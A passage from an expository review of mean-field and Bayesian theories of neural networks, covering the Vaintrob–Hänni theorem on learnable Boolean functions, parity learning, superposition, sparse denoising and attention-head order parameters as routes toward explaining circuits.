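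The sampled networks in this test started close to the target. Networks that started from random weights quickly reached the error of the universal phase and then got stuck. When the target's output weights had only a few possible values, the time to escape grew exponentially with d, both for posterior sampling and the Adam optimiser. For Gaussian output weights, the experiments did not settle whether training is hard. As in modular addition, ordinary training may therefore never reach the specialised neurons that the posterior predicts.

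### From estimate to explanation

The scaling argument of Rubin and colleagues has the same limitation, since it describes equilibrium and not the path of training. Its rules for how a feature passes from one layer to the next are heuristic, and Rubin and colleagues leave proofs to future work. The exact calculation gives a lower bound on the amount of data, D, but each candidate pattern can only overestimate the quantity in that bound, so the result is not a strict bound. If the candidates don't include the pattern that gives the lowest value, the estimate of the required data is too high and the predicted structure is wrong.

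This matters for the fourth requirement, derivation from the task. The theorist has to know that the target depends on z before proposing that neurons follow z. The theorist can then use the argument to work out how many neurons do so, in which layer, and with how much data. This goes further than showing that a circuit is possible, but it only selects among circuits already proposed and does not discover new ones.

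The examples also involve only one or a few features, on simple synthetic inputs. Language models often represent more features than they have neurons, so features share neurons (superposition). Rubin and colleagues list interactions among many features, including superposition, as an open problem. Until someone solves it, researchers cannot simply multiply the penalty for a single specialised neuron by the number of features in a real task.

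## Boolean circuits in infinitely wide networks

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, start from the function a network has to learn rather than a list of candidate circuits. They prove that, in the mean-field regime, an infinitely wide network of fixed depth learns a function from a manageable number of examples exactly when a network of manageable width can compute it. The infinite network's neurons are independent in the usual mean-field sense, so the theorem is directly relevant to the argument that independent neurons cannot form circuits.

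### What the theorem covers

The inputs are strings of d bits, each +1 or −1, and all 2^d strings are equally likely. The target assigns each string a number between −1 and 1. As in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's classifiers, the hidden layers divide by √N and the output divides by N. All weights have independent Gaussian priors, and the activation function is bounded. Training multiplies the prior probability of each network by

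exp(−NβE),

where E is the network's mean squared error on D random examples and β does not grow with N. Without the factor N, the prior would outweigh the data in a very wide network, because the cost of moving the output grows in proportion to N under mean-field scaling. In the terms of the scaling argument, the noise level κ shrinks like 1/N.

A quantity is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of d as d grows. For d = 100, the cube of d is a million, whereas the number of possible inputs is about 10³⁰. The theorem concerns a family of targets, one for each d, and shows that the following statements are either all true or all false:

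- The infinitely wide network learns the target from polynomially many examples.
- A network of some polynomial width learns the target from polynomially many examples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target.

Learning and computing here mean that the mean squared error over all inputs tends to zero as d grows.

The lazy regime has no such guarantee. In *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff* (2024), Hänni suggested that networks in the lazy limit learn Boolean functions in a way closer to fitting a polynomial than to finding a small circuit. Consistent with this, kernel methods need too much data to learn parities. The mean-field posterior learns them from polynomially many examples, because a network with one hidden layer of about d neurons can compute any parity.

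### The cost of a function per neuron

The proof depends on how rarely a random network computes the target by chance. Let P be the probability that an untrained network of width N has a mean squared error of at most ε over all 2^d inputs. Vaintrob and Hänni define the reduced entropy of the target as

s = −(1/N) · log P

in the limit of infinite N. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

The simplest example is a network whose last hidden neurons all have activity 1, so that the output is the average of N standard Gaussian weights. Let the target be 1 for every input and ε be 0.25, so the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The average has variance 1/N, so it reaches 0.5 with probability roughly exp(−N/8), and the reduced entropy is 1/8 of a nat per neuron. If the sum of the weights were multiplied by 1/√N instead of 1/N, the output would have variance 1 and the probability would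 be about 0.24 at every width. Under mean-field scaling, the probability falls exponentially with N because the average weight across the whole population of neurons has to shift.

Every target has a finite reduced entropy, since a network with about 2^d neurons can memorise the target's value on every input. The mean-field network can learn a function from polynomially many examples exactly when the function's reduced entropy is polynomial in d. The proof requires converting a small network into a wide one and a wide network into a small one.

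### Cloning a small network

Suppose that a network with two neurons in each hidden layer already computes the target. On some input, the two lower neurons have activities 0.6 and 0.4, and an upper neuron has weights 3 and −1 on them. Its preactivation is

(3 · 0.6 − 1 · 0.4)/√2 = 0.99.

To build a network of width 200, replace each neuron with 100 copies and divide the weights between hidden layers by √100 = 10. Each copy of the upper neuron then receives 100 inputs of 0.6 with weight 0.3 and 100 inputs of 0.4 with weight −0.1:

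(100 · 0.3 · 0.6 − 100 · 0.1 · 0.4)/√200 = 0.99.

The squared weights into the neuron still add up to 10. The output weights need no rescaling because the output is an average over neurons, and copying every neuron the same number of times doesn't change the average.

An exact copy has probability zero under the prior, so the proof constrains only two sums for each copy of the upper neuron. Its 100 weights from the first group must add up to about 30, and its 100 weights from the second group to about −10. The other 198 directions in the space of its incoming weights stay random. All the neurons in a group have nearly the same activity, so the effects of random weight variations that add up to zero within the group almost cancel.

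Individual weights thus keep their usual random size of about 1, and the circuit exists only as a shift of 0.3 or −0.1 in their averages. With a million copies of each neuron, the larger shift would shrink to 0.003. A researcher who examined single weights would find only noise, although the whole network would compute the target.

Each of the two sums, divided by √100, is a standard Gaussian variable under the prior. It falls within 0.1 of 3 with a probability of about 0.0009 and within 0.1 of −1 with a probability of about 0.05. The negative log probabilities of these events are about 7 and 3 nats, which add up to about 10 nats for each copy of this neuron. A network ten times as wide contains ten times as many copies, but the negative log probability per neuron is the same.

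The tolerance lets the copies in a group differ slightly, and the random weights turn these differences into noise in the next layer. Vaintrob and Hänni prove that the noise grows by at most a constant factor per layer, so a small enough tolerance keeps the output close to the original at any fixed depth. Tightening the tolerance adds little entropy because the entropy depends on the tolerance's logarithm. Reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 adds only about 9 nats for the two sums. If a network of polynomial width computes the target, the target's reduced entropy is therefore polynomial too.

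### Reducing a wide network to a small one

The reverse conversion begins with an infinitely wide network whose target has low reduced entropy. The output is an average over the neurons in the last hidden layer, so a random sample of them is enough to estimate it. Suppose each neuron contributes a number between −1 and 1, and d = 100. With 20,000 sampled neurons, the chance of an error above 0.1 on even one of the 10³⁰ inputs is less than one in a trillion. So few neurons suffice because the chance of a large error on any given input falls exponentially with the sample size.

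The earlier layers are harder because an upper neuron's preactivation sums over infinitely many lower neurons and changes if we discard most of them. Vaintrob and Hänni therefore construct new incoming weights for the neurons they keep. They treat a preactivation as a function of the input and split it into components along the eigenvectors of the lower layer's kernel. Since no activity exceeds 1, the eigenvalues sum to at most 1, so at most 100 of them can be 0.01 or larger. Vaintrob and Hänni call the few directions with large eigenvalues active and the others lazy.

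For the active directions, the construction uses weights that reproduce each neuron's learned components. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of sampled neurons. For the lazy directions, it replaces the trained values with new draws from the prior.

Setting the lazy components to zero can change a neuron's average behaviour, because these components, though individually small, can together add random variation of order one to its preactivation. With a very steep activation function that rises from 0 to 1 at zero, an active part of 0.5 alone gives an activity of 1. If the lazy part adds Gaussian variation with standard deviation 1, the average activity over many such neurons is 0.69. The lazy part must therefore have the right distribution, although its particular values do not matter.

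The central lemma shows that if all lazy eigenvalues are below λ, the new draw changes a neuron's average activity on any input by at most c√λ, where c measures how strongly training pushes on the lazy directions. For c = 10 and λ = 0.000001, the change is at most 0.01. Low reduced entropy keeps c polynomial, so a polynomial number of active directions is enough to make the error small.

Vaintrob and Hänni work from the last layer back to the first to obtain a network of polynomial width that agrees closely with the infinite one on every input. Close agreement on every input is a much stronger property than a similar average error, and the proof that the infinite network generalises relies on it.

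### Why the infinite network generalises

An infinitely wide network that fits the training examples also does well on other inputs, despite having unlimited parameters, because the posterior consists almost entirely of networks that closely match some network of polynomial width. Those smaller networks have a polynomial number of parameters, so with polynomially many examples, all of them have nearly the same error on the training set as on all inputs.

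The converse uses memorisation. A network with about D neurons can memorise any D examples, and cloning this network lets a wide network fit them with a polynomial penalty per neuron. Training therefore moves the posterior only a limited distance from the prior. If most of the posterior probability is on accurate networks, then accurate networks must have prior probability at least exp(−N·s) for some polynomial s.

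In this setting, the theorem supports the Discretization Hypothesis, since any function that can be learned from polynomially many examples at finite width can also be learned from polynomially many at infinite width. However, d and d⁵ examples both count as polynomial, so finite-width networks could still need far less data.

The proof has two gaps. It relies largely on earlier work for the existence of the mean-field limit, and sketches the argument for a fixed training set. It also links infinite width to polynomial width without covering the finite widths in between, where averages over neurons still fluctuate and the proof would need a further assumption.

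### Neurons with jobs

The theorem implies that independent neurons can together compute complicated functions. To explain how, Vaintrob describes neurons as having "jobs". In a simplified version of the theory, each neuron in a layer has one job from a finite list, and the weight between two neurons in adjacent layers depends only on their jobs. Jobs are a simple case of the hidden labels in Aldous and Hoover's theorem.

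The XOR of four bits is a small example. When each bit is written as +1 or −1, the XOR is the product x₁x₂x₃x₄. If the activation function is 0 for negative inputs, equals the input between 0 and 1, and is 1 for larger inputs, then four kinds of neuron in the first hidden layer and three in the second are enough to compute this product.

| Layer | Job | Preactivation | Activity is 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
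| First | A | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ and x₂ are both +1 |
| First | B | x₁ + x₂ + 1 | at least one of x₁ and x₂ is +1 |
| First | C | x₃ + x₄ − 1 | x₃ and x₄ are both +1 |
| First | D | x₃ + x₄ + 1 | at least one of x₃ and x₄ is +1 |
| Second | E | (B − A) + (D − C) | at least one pair contains different bits |
| Second | F | (B − A) + (D − C) − 1 | both pairs contain different bits |
| Second | G | 1 | always |

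In the second layer's formulas, A stands for the activity of a neuron with job A, and likewise for the other letters. The difference B − A is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they are equal. The output is

G − 2E + 2F,

which is −1 if exactly one pair contains different bits and +1 otherwise, as the product requires.

Now let both hidden layers have N = 10,000 neurons. We randomly assign each neuron in the first layer one of the jobs A, B, C and D, and each neuron in the second layer one of the jobs E, F and G. E and F neurons have a weight of 4/√N = 0.04 on every B and D neuron and −0.04 on every A and C neuron. G neurons have incoming weights of zero. The output weights are −6 for E, 6 for F and 3 for G.

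Each first-layer job goes to about 2,500 neurons, give or take 43, and each second-layer job to about 3,333, give or take 47. These variations typically change the output by less than 0.1, so its sign is almost certain to be right for all 16 inputs. Although each neuron's job is independent of the others, the weights have the signs needed for the layers to produce the right output together. If the signs of the weights from A and C were swapped with those from B and D, the output would be close to +1 for every input.

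The neurons are independent only given the list of jobs and the weights between them. This circuit pairs x₁ with x₂, but the symmetry of the task equally allows x₁ to pair with x₃ or x₄. If each training run settled on one pairing at random, finding a neuron that compares x₁ with x₃ would imply that other neurons compare x₂ with x₄. The neurons would then be dependent when averaged over runs but still independent draws within each run, as in de Finetti's theorem. Vaintrob and Hänni allow for this by letting the limit be a mixture of several solutions to the mean-field equations.

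The argument from independence does not account for this shared background. Neurons do not coordinate in pairs, but they don't need to if each one fills a role from the same set. The whole population determines that set, so training can change it.

In the full theory, the possible roles of a neuron don't form a finite list. A neuron's role is its set of preactivations on all the training examples, and kernels replace the table of weights between roles. The set of possible roles therefore depends on the amount of training data, not on the network's width.

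Vaintrob and Greenspan point out that such a background describes a system well only if its parts are highly connected. A fully connected layer easily meets this condition. The approximation is poor for the two-dimensional Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each atom interacts only with its nearest neighbours. Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing strings is also sparsely connected, with 12 nodes and 9 edges.

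### No limit on the number of copies

Jobs provide distinct roles and matching connections between layers, but they do not make a circuit small. Doubling the width of the XOR network doubles the number of neurons with each job.

The theorem's assumptions force this redundancy. Low reduced entropy keeps the average squared output weight below a bound that does not grow with N. In networks such as the sigmoidal classifiers of van Meegen and Sompolinsky, if M neurons together supply an output of 1, their squared output weights must add up to at least N²/M. If the bound is 100, the squared output weights of the whole layer add up to at most 100N, so M must be at least N/100, which is one percent of the layer at any width.

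The theorem requires a bounded activation function, so it does not apply to the ReLU networks in which van Meegen and Sompolinsky found individual neurons with distinct roles.

The wide network does contain a small circuit in a weaker sense. A polynomial number of its neurons, with newly constructed connections, can replace all the others. But the learning rule does not remove the redundant neurons or mark which ones to keep.

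### Which functions, but not which circuit

Many circuits can compute the same function. Four-bit XOR also has a solution with one hidden layer, in which neurons respond to the number of bits equal to +1 instead of comparing pairs of bits. A deeper network could use either method. Cloning shows that both have some probability under the prior, and the theorem applies regardless of which is more probable under the posterior.

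In principle, small differences between circuits become decisive in the infinite-width limit. If two circuits fit the data equally well, but one has a penalty of 7 nats per neuron and the other has a penalty of 8, the first is exp(1,000) times more probable in a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. Predicting the mechanism would require calculating these penalties accurately for a particular task, but the bounds in the proof are accurate only up to a polynomial, which is far too coarse. The theory therefore defines what to calculate but does not yet derive the circuit from the task.

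The bounds also worsen quickly with depth, because the exponents of the polynomials grow in proportion to it. For example, if the number of examples needed were 1,000 raised to the power of the depth, a network of depth 2 would need a million examples and one of depth 10 would need 10³⁰. Vaintrob and Hänni add that their conversions between wide and narrow networks do not preserve depth, whereas complexity theorists classify circuits by depth as well as size. They therefore present the connection with small circuits as a motivation, not a theorem.

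The result may not depend much on the exact prior. Vaintrob has since announced a series of papers, written with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, in which various reasonable priors on the weights also favour functions with small circuits when the depth is fixed. The assumption that inputs are uniformly random bit strings is a more serious limitation for interpretability. Text and images make up a tiny share of all possible inputs, so a network could have a tiny average error over all strings and still fail on text and images.

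### XOR of 1,000 bits

The theorem's most important limitation is that it concerns Bayesian learning. In the discussion of *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, which announced a talk by Hänni about this work, a reader asked whether the theorem implies that a stack of layers with a few thousand neurons each can learn the XOR of 1,000 bits. A tree of two-bit XORs computes this function with about 2,000 gates and a depth of 10. The short answer was "yes for bayesian learning, no for gradient descent".

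The theorem does not cover the tree, because the tree's depth grows with the logarithm of the number of bits. But XOR does not need a deep circuit, and Vaintrob mentions in the same discussion that Hänni has a depth-two construction. In a standard shallow solution, about 1,000 neurons each compare the number of positive bits with a different threshold.

Even a polynomial penalty may be very large. Under the prior, each input weight is typically about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, in size. If a threshold neuron needs a weight of size 1 on every bit, those weights alone add 500,000 nats per neuron to the penalty. The positive answer is therefore about how the number of examples grows with the number of bits, and the theorem gives no useful figure for 1,000 bits.

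Gradient descent fails on the version of the problem in which the learner must find an unknown subset of relevant bits, but a computer can find the subset quickly by solving linear equations. *The subset parity learning problem* explains that the parity is the dot product, modulo 2, of the input and a list of zeros and ones that marks the subset. Each example therefore gives one linear equation for that list, and slightly more than 1,000 random examples usually determine it.

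*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) traces the failure of gradient-based methods to low cross-predictability, a measure of how strongly two randomly chosen targets correlate on average. Because different parities are uncorrelated, this measure is only 2^(−d) for random subsets of d bits. The gradient, which is an average over examples, is then almost the same whichever subset is correct, and a little noise can hide the difference. The Bayesian posterior avoids this problem by definition, because it weights every possible network by its fit to the data, without a search.

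This impossibility result shows that a small circuit can dominate the posterior while ordinary training has no practical way to reach it. The barriers in modular addition and in Barbier and colleagues' networks pointed to the same problem, and for parities there is a proof. The result does not apply when the function is a single one known in advance, such as the XOR of all 1,000 bits, because a network could start with weights that happen to suit it.

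Training can succeed if the targets include the intermediate steps, a setup Vaintrob calls XOR "with advice". For four bits, the network must output x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and x₁x₂x₃x₄, and for more bits it must output every XOR in the tree. According to Vaintrob's comments on *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, no impossibility result rules out gradient descent on this task, and ordinary networks learn it in practice. Kernel methods still provably need exponential time or data.

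Vaintrob and a collaborator are studying such networks with up to 16 bits, and their early observations suggest that the mechanism changes with the size of the task. With 8 bits, the first layer already learns something about the full 8-bit XOR. With 16 bits, the early layers clearly learn the 4-bit and 8-bit XORs first, and the network then combines them into the 16-bit XOR. The results also slowly stabilize as width increases, as they would if a mean-field limit existed for this kind of training.

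The 16-bit networks come close to a multi-step circuit learned by gradient descent in a setting where mean-field theory may apply. But the evidence is preliminary, and the training labels include the answer to every intermediate step, so the networks did not have to learn which steps to compute.

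## Networks that run many circuits at once

Most of these theories describe a network that learns one task and has far more neurons than the task needs, but a language model has to do a vast number of things with the same neurons. Sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features from the hidden layers of such models (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026, *Emergent phases of superposition*), and the layers have far fewer neurons than that. The exact count means little because it depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, which the researcher chooses. In a larger dictionary, a single "scientist" feature can split into separate features for Einstein and Turing (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*). Still, the models appear to hold more features than neurons, which researchers call superposition.

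### Three features in two neurons

Two neurons can represent three features if each feature has its own pattern of activity:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

These directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer takes the inner product of the activity with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. If only A is active, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. If A and B are both active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which pick out the right features but at half strength.

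In a wide layer, random directions work almost as well. With N = 1,000 neurons and d = 10,000 features, two random directions overlap by about 1/√N, or 0.03, so k other active features disturb the reading of a given feature by about √(k/N). If the next layer counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, then with 10 active features the disturbance is about 0.1, and the layer wrongly detects an absent feature on only about one input in 350. With 50 active features the disturbance is 0.22, and the layer wrongly detects more than 100 absent features on every input. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

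Better ways of reading the features raise this limit. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a width nearly proportional to k². Methods that search for the smallest set of features that explains the activity need a width proportional only to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Guo and colleagues trained networks to reproduce 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of them active at a time, after passing them through a narrow layer. Networks with the narrowest layers represented some features well and dropped the others almost completely, even though nothing distinguished the two groups beforehand. As the layer widened, the networks represented more features, and eventually all of them.

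Their theory replaces the interference on each feature with Gaussian noise, a mean-field approximation that averages over features instead of neurons. Dropping a feature causes the same error at any width, while representing it causes interference that shrinks as N grows. The two balance at a width of order

k · log(d/k).

Doubling the number of active features from 50 to 100 raises this width by about 74 percent, while doubling the total number of features to 20,000 raises it by only 13 percent. The trained networks followed this prediction closely, but they only had to store and recover features, not compute anything with them.

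### Why the width cannot simply go to infinity

An infinite-width limit usually keeps the task fixed while N grows, which removes superposition. If the layer in the example grows from 1,000 to 100,000 neurons, the interference from 50 active features falls from 0.22 to 0.02. The layer also has enough neurons to give each of the 10,000 features ten of its own, so the limit describes a network that does not need to share neurons between features.

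To preserve superposition, the number of features has to grow with the width. But each neuron then has more weights to describe, and the number of unknowns in the saddle-point equations grows too, as it does in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's theory.

In the discussion of *Mean field sequence*, a reader asked whether the method could work for networks with very little space. Vaintrob replied that features in superposition behave like "just independent theories" that interact through a term representing interference. Vaintrob added that at small widths the usual mean-field setting no longer applies and the theory needs heavy modification. The reply refers to a model of a sparse denoising task.

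### Sparse denoising

The task comes from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), which describes hand-designed networks that compute the logical AND of every pair of features while the features share neurons. Interference between features adds errors, so the network has to remove errors from its intermediate results. The paper shows that suitable weights exist but does not study whether training finds them.

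Vaintrob (2026), in *A tale of three theories*, informally describes work on that question with Zohar Ringel and Lucas Teixeira. The network's input is a list of d numbers, of which two or three are 1 and the rest are 0, with a little Gaussian noise added to each. The network has to remove the noise, which amounts to rounding each number to 0 or 1. Its one hidden layer has N neurons, where N is smaller than d, so the features must share neurons.

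Two choices make the task easier to analyse. The activation function is tanh(z)³, which maps small preactivations almost to zero. For example, it turns 0.1 into 0.001 but 1.5 into 0.74. Vaintrob also rebalanced the loss, because nearly all the correct answers are zero and a network could do well under ordinary squared error by always returning zeros.

The theory's basic unit is a pair of one neuron and one feature. Each pair has two weights, one from the feature's input to the neuron and one from the neuron to the feature's output. With 3,072 features and 1,024 neurons, there are about three million pairs, and the theory treats them as nearly independent draws from one distribution over the two weights. A distribution over whole neurons would have to cover 6,144 weights per draw.

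In the trained networks, the pairs formed clusters. Most input weights were close to zero, and the others were near 1.5 or −1.5. Each neuron therefore took input from only some of the features. Its nonzero input weights all had the same sign, but which sign it was made no difference, because reversing all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves its contribution unchanged.

Vaintrob's simplified theory suggests that almost any random assignment is close to optimal. Suppose, for illustration, that each neuron has a 5 percent chance of reading each feature. Then about 51 neurons read each feature, and two features share between two and three neurons on average. About 8 percent of pairs share none, and about 5 percent share six or more.

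Physicists call a system frustrated when no arrangement can satisfy all of its constraints at once. The standard example is three magnets in a triangle, each of which can point up or down and tends to point the opposite way from its neighbours. At least two must point the same way, so no arrangement satisfies every pair. Large frustrated systems have many irregular arrangements that are about equally good. In the denoising network, some features have to share neurons, and once training has settled which features use which neurons, the irregularities in that assignment act like frozen noise. A feature that shares more neurons than usual needs slightly different weights, so the weights spread out around the centre of each cluster.

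To test this, Vaintrob and Teixeira trained a network with 1,024 neurons and 3,072 features on effectively unlimited data. They compared it with a network without superposition, which had the same number of weights but more neurons than features. That network's weights took just five values, apart from numerical error. The weights of the network with superposition formed similar clusters, but each cluster was spread out.

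The theory predicts that every cluster is Gaussian in a suitable limit. The central cluster looked roughly Gaussian, but the two outer ones had further structure and possibly contained two types of pair. Vaintrob attributes this to the network's small size and to structure that the simple theory leaves out. A version with a more common activation function and loss also formed clusters, but the pairs in one cluster depended on those in another, so a theory would have to describe them two at a time.

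The experiment supports the idea that assignments are random and frozen, but only partly confirms the predicted distribution. The post compares the prediction with the experiment by plotting the weights, and it does not include the full theory. The result is partly encouraging for explaining circuits, because neurons end up with different roles and their outgoing weights match their incoming ones. But the theory predicts only the statistics of these roles, and the network performs the same simple step for every feature.

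### Circuits that share a weight budget

Vaintrob extends the idea to circuits in general. Circuits that run on the same neurons have to share resources, especially the total size of the weights, so each circuit is under much stronger pressure to keep its weights small than it would be alone. The circuits thus regularise one another. Vaintrob conjectures that, even in a network with the usual output factor of 1/√N, each circuit can behave as if it were alone in a mean-field network.

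A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Dividing the output by N instead of √N has the same effect as keeping √N and making the output weights √N times smaller. For N = 10,000, the squared output weights then add up to about 1 instead of 10,000. If 10,000 circuits share a total of 10,000 equally, each circuit's squared output weights add up to 1, the same as for a single circuit in a mean-field network. With only 100 circuits, each would get 100, which lies between the two regimes.

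However, ordinary weight decay does not impose a fixed total. In the denoising network, every feature has its own incoming and outgoing weights, so weight decay alone would not make the features compete. They compete through interference, because a larger weight for one feature adds noise to the readings of others. The average squared error from this noise grows with the square of the weight, as a weight penalty would. This is probably why Vaintrob calls the interaction a "mass term", the physicists' name for a term proportional to the square of a field.

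Vaintrob thinks the mutual regularisation can be worked out completely for sparse denoising, but has not yet published the calculation. The conjecture has no comparable example for circuits with several steps.

Vaintrob also gives reasons for doubt. Some networks may combine mean-field and Gaussian behaviour so closely that one cannot analyse the two separately, and the full denoising theory is probably an example. The theory is cleanest for Bayesian learning, whereas real networks learn by gradient descent.

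A more basic problem is that a circuit may depend on a single neuron or a small group with no redundancy, whereas mean-field theory assumes that no single neuron matters. Losing one of 50 neurons that contribute equally to reading a feature weakens the reading by 2 percent, but losing the only neuron that reads it destroys the circuit. Vaintrob cites a scaling argument by Rubin and colleagues, as well as vision models in which individual neurons have clear functions, and expects such circuits to need a separate theory.

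Vaintrob therefore does not expect mean-field theory with mutual regularisation to explain finite networks completely, but hopes it will explain simpler mechanisms that many neurons share, possibly including induction heads.

### Attention heads as a test

An induction head depends on an earlier head that copies each token (a word or part of a word) to the next position. The induction head can then find positions where the copied token matches the current one and predict the token at those positions. The copying head in *Phase Transitions in Attention* is this earlier head. The theory describes its attention with two order parameters, one for attending equally to every position and one for attending to the previous position.

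Lavie, Fischer and colleagues tested the theory on sequences of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of five. The model had an internal dimension of 10,000, and they trained ten networks at each of 14 dataset sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences. With softmax attention, the predicted jump to copying came at about 300 sequences. The two order parameters captured essentially the whole attention pattern.

The agreement is impressive, but the test is narrow. The training labels were the previous tokens, so the network did not have to learn that copying would help with a later step. The team also started posterior sampling from networks already trained with Adam, so the agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it would be from independent starts. A two-layer model, in which the copying head would feed an induction head, remains future work.

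Catteau and colleagues studied two heads together, using sequences of ten positions with 2,000 numbers at each. They also related how much data heads need to specialise to how long they take when every training step uses a fresh example. This helps separate delays caused by too little data from delays caused by the optimiser. Their formulas depend on an unproved assumption from spin-glass theory, although the simulations support it.

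Other theorists average over heads as earlier theories average over neurons. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) treats the parameters of a layer's heads as draws from a distribution and analyses training mathematically. For untrained transformers, *Neural Network Quantum Field Theory from Transformer Architectures* (2026) shows that one head generally stays non-Gaussian even at infinite width. The non-Gaussian part shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of heads, which is about 8 percent for a layer with 12 heads, compared with 0.01 percent for 1/N in a layer of 10,000 neurons. An average over heads is therefore a much rougher approximation than an average over neurons, and an individual head is more likely to matter.

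### A few circuits and an averaged background

If some circuits depend on particular neurons while others spread over whole layers, a theory could use renormalisation to treat the two kinds differently. Physicists use renormalisation to average out a system's fine detail and adjust the remaining parameters so that the coarser description still gives the right large-scale measurements. In a magnet, for example, they can replace each block of neighbouring atoms with one average atom and recalculate how strongly the blocks interact.

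A reader challenged Vaintrob and Greenspan on whether this method assumes too much uniformity in a network. The reader asked whether it could be used to learn anything about how a tiger's tissues differ, given chemical measurements from all over the tiger. Vaintrob answered with the example of a semiconductor, a regular crystal with scattered impurities. Near one impurity, physicists can treat the closest few impurities individually and average over those further away. Vaintrob hopes to model a network's behaviour similarly, as a few discrete circuits plus an averaged background representing all the others.

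Suppose a circuit in the layer with 10,000 features checks for one feature, using the threshold of 0.5, while 50 others are active. Circuit tests like those of Gao et al. and Marks et al. would replace the interference from the others with its average, which is zero, so the isolated circuit would make no mistakes. If the interference is instead modeled as Gaussian noise of size 0.22, the circuit wrongly detects the feature in about 1.3 percent of the cases where it is absent, as the full network does.

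Modeling the other features as a Gaussian background would be misleading if one of them overlapped the first feature by 0.6. The overlapping feature alone would trigger a false detection, and treating it as noise would hide a systematic error. The model would have to include it among the circuits it treats individually.

Greenspan and colleagues say that a coarse model needs separation of scales, which means that, given the coarse description, changes in the neglected details must not alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. They want bounds that hold even for rare and dangerous behaviour, which is much harder to achieve than matching average errors. They also warn that some details seem to matter less with averaging but still decisively affect the large-scale behaviour.

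This is still mostly a research plan. Greenspan and colleagues propose, as future work, a toy model of how features combine across scales and a general tool for extracting such structure from real networks. Existing results cover separate parts of the plan, such as the renormalisation of kernels, synthetic data with a known hierarchy and a possible way to identify features from the tangent kernel. Vaintrob's modest suggestion for immediate use is that researchers who have explained a network in terms of features should measure the correlations in what the explanation leaves out and model that remainder as nearly Gaussian noise.
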